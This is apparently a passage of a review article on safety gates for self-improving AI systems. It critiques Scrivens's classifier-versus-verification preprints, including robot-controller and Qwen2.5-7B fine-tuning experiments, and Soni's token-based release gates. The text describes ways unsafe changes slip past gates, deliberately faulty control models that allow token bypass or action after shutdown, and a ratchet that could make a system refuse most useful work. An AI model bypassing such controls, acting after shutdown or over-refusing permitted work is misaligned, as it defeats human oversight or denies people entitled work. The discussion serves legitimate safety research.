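Suppose 1% of safe changes have features that no unsafe change has. Correcting a spelling mistake in a help text might be an example. A gate can accept these changes and reject everything else. Its false-accept rate is zero and it accepts 1% of safe changes at every step, so it meets both conditions. This holds even if the other 99% overlap completely with unsafe changes.

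Scrivens also gives a geometric argument for overlap. If the gate compresses hundreds of parameters into a few features and random changes can point in any direction, then safe and unsafe changes can have nearly the same features. This is plausible for random changes and crude features, but less so when a developer restricts the system to a limited set of changes, which Scrivens lists as a case where the result doesn't apply.

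Given the overlap, the bound covers any yes-or-no rule that uses the same features, even if a committee of classifiers or a person applies it. The limit comes from the information in the features, so replacing a learned classifier with another kind of judge helps only if the new judge has more information.

### Eighteen classifiers and a simulated robot

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested classifiers on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. At each step, a program added random noise to the parameters. A change counted as unsafe if the robot then entered an obstacle in a full simulation. About 19% of changes to a safe network left it safe.

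Eighteen classifier configurations tried to predict which changes were safe. Three were gates designed for this task, which ran for 500 steps.

| Gate | Average false-accept rate | Average accept rate for safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained once | 37% | 42% |
| The same, retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
| Hybrid with an adaptive boundary | 9% | 5% |

The other 15 configurations combined standard methods with different features and 1,000 training examples. They included a deep network that labelled every training example correctly. In testing, its false-accept rates added up to 52 and its accept rates for safe changes to 66, so it accepted safe changes only slightly more often than unsafe ones. Scrivens reports that all 18 failed the two conditions.

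These results are weak evidence for the theorem because the classifiers barely separated safe changes from unsafe ones. Two of the three task-specific gates accepted unsafe changes more often than safe ones. The deep network had evidently memorized its training examples, which is easy with 1,000 examples and 240 inputs. In three more robot simulations, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations between safe and unsafe changes.

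The standard classifiers were also bound to fail the test. They kept a fixed threshold, so their false-accept rate stayed roughly constant and their total risk had to grow without limit, whereas the theorem is about gates that become stricter. In another experiment, with artificial data separated by two standard deviations, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones at its usual threshold. By Scrivens's formula, a stricter threshold would have allowed a classifier to accept up to 95 safe changes in 500 steps with a total risk of 1. Testing whether real classifiers come close to that number would have been more informative.

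### Accepting only nearby changes

Scrivens proposes replacing classification with verification, in which a gate accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Start with a controller that passes a full simulation in a fixed set of scenarios, and record its clearance m, the closest it comes to an obstacle in any of them.
2. Find a number L such that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant.
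3. Accept any change that stays within a distance of m/L from the original parameters, and reject everything else.

A change within this radius moves the path by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle in those scenarios. Checking the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while the full simulation took 410.

In the main experiment, the clearance was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At the original size, the gate would have accepted fewer than one change in a million.

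The radius in this run also wasn't proven, because Scrivens had estimated L by trying several hundred changes and multiplying the largest observed effect by 2.5. For another controller of the same size, the mathematical bound gave a radius of only 0.0021. Changes in the main experiment typically had a length of about 0.0051, so a radius of 0.0021 would have excluded almost all of them.

The distance rule is itself a yes-or-no classifier, although Scrivens presents the gap between classifiers and verifiers as a difference in kind. The rule has a zero false-accept rate because it uses all 240 parameters and relies on a region that contains only safe changes. The overlap assumption rules out any such region, so it can't hold for a gate that uses all the parameters, but it can hold for the 13 summary features that some of the classifiers used. The formal contrast is therefore between a gate that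 uses a summary and one that uses all the parameters. A classifier trained on all the parameters could learn a similar rule, although it would be hard to prove that it had.

The distance rule also meets the second condition in an unsatisfying way. It can accept infinitely many useful changes, but this doesn't imply unlimited improvement, because the system never moves more than the radius from where it began. In one experiment, optimizing the controller inside the radius improved its performance by about 3%.

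To allow larger improvements, Scrivens chained the regions together. Whenever the system neared the edge of one region, a full simulation tested the new controller, and the program calculated a new radius around it. With ten regions, the robot's performance improved by about 10%, but in the run Scrivens tabulates, its clearance shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. In a version with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, four of five runs had no false accepts, but one had six in 400 checks. A valid proof would have ruled those out, so the estimated constants were probably too small.

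Chaining requires a full safety test for every new region, so the original problem recurs in that test. If the test wrongly passes an unsafe system one time in 1,000, the risk again adds up over thousands of regions.

### The same method on a language model

Scrivens also applied chaining to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, during 200 fine-tuning steps that could change about 1.26 million parameters. The safety test consisted of ten adversarial prompts. The distance rule accepted 158 steps without a test, and the model passed the test at each of the other 42.

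A second run used 50 prompts. The distance rule accepted about as many steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 tests and still counted as unsafe at the end, with a score of 0.98. So the ten-prompt test probably missed problems in the first run. Scrivens says that the zero false-accept rate depends on the estimated constants, and that the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether ten prompts are an adequate measure of safety.

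The radius may also be too large. Scrivens calculated it by dividing 1.0 by the estimated constant, which seems to allow the safety score to fall by a full point. If a score of 0.98 already counts as unsafe, a radius that permits such a fall does not guarantee safety. Using a mathematical bound instead of an estimate would be safer but slower. Scrivens calculates that only about two fine-tuning steps would fit inside the proven radius for a model of this size.

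A safety gate doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever it can't prove safe, as the distance rule does. This weakens a common argument against verification, which is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Defining safety is a harder problem for language models. A proof covers only the definition someone has written down, and nobody has defined a harmful answer as clearly as we can define entering a circle.

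Both papers are preprints by Scrivens alone, and nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the experiments. The inequality is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't follow that safety gates should be built on verification instead of classification. A classifier can avoid the bound if it has better information or if the safe changes are easy to recognize, and the verifier in the experiments depended on estimates and tests that can also be wrong.

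### Falsifiable release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026), also by a single author, takes a more modest approach. It proposes proving a few simple properties of the software around the model and checking them again before every release, rather than trying to prove that a changed system is safe.

Each new capability has to pass a set of automatic tests that the developer writes before building it. This prevents the developer, or a system that improves itself, from choosing easier tests after seeing the results. Every release must also pass all earlier tests and preserve a short list of rules. Two of them matter most here:

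- **One route to action.** A model can propose an action, but a separate control program has to approve it and issue a single-use token. The parts of the software that act on the world accept nothing without a matching token.
- **Stricter by default.** The system may make its own rules stricter without help, but a person has to approve any change that makes them looser.

Soni built a system on these principles for running AI agents and checked a simplified model of its control logic. A program checked all 291 possible states of the model and found no way to act without a token. To show that the checker could find such a flaw, Soni also ran it on versions with deliberate faults. The checker found a route around the token in four steps, an action after a shutdown order in eight and a reused token in five.

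A separate gate determines whether the system may adopt a change to its own abilities. The change must strictly improve verified correctness, withstand attempts to break it, be reversible in one step, and succeed on tests that include at least one new one. The system can't edit these criteria, and its own confidence doesn't count. In one run with a small language model, accepted changes raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

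The checks rule out bypassing the control program, but they don't establish that its decisions are right. A learned score of novelty and risk, which Soni excludes from the proof, influences whether the control program approves an action. If a dangerous action scores too low, the control program may issue a token and let it proceed without breaking any verified rule. The classifier's reliability still has to be measured by testing. Soni's system blocked all 432 attacks in one test, but even if these had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.7%.

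The rule about stricter settings is a different response to Scrivens's two conditions. An unattended system can only become more cautious, so it may eventually refuse most useful work, and people have to decide when to loosen it. This limits the damage from an automatic mistake but gives up the goal of useful change without human involvement. The result also depends on how well those people judge each request.

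Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive checks cover small models of the software, not every possible state of the real system, and that the accuracy gains come from a single run. All the results also come from Soni's own tests, which Soni calls the fundamental limitation of any safety claim. Soni plans to address this with a long deployment that has failure criteria fixed in advance and an open challenge in which outsiders attack the system. Neither was complete when the paper appeared.
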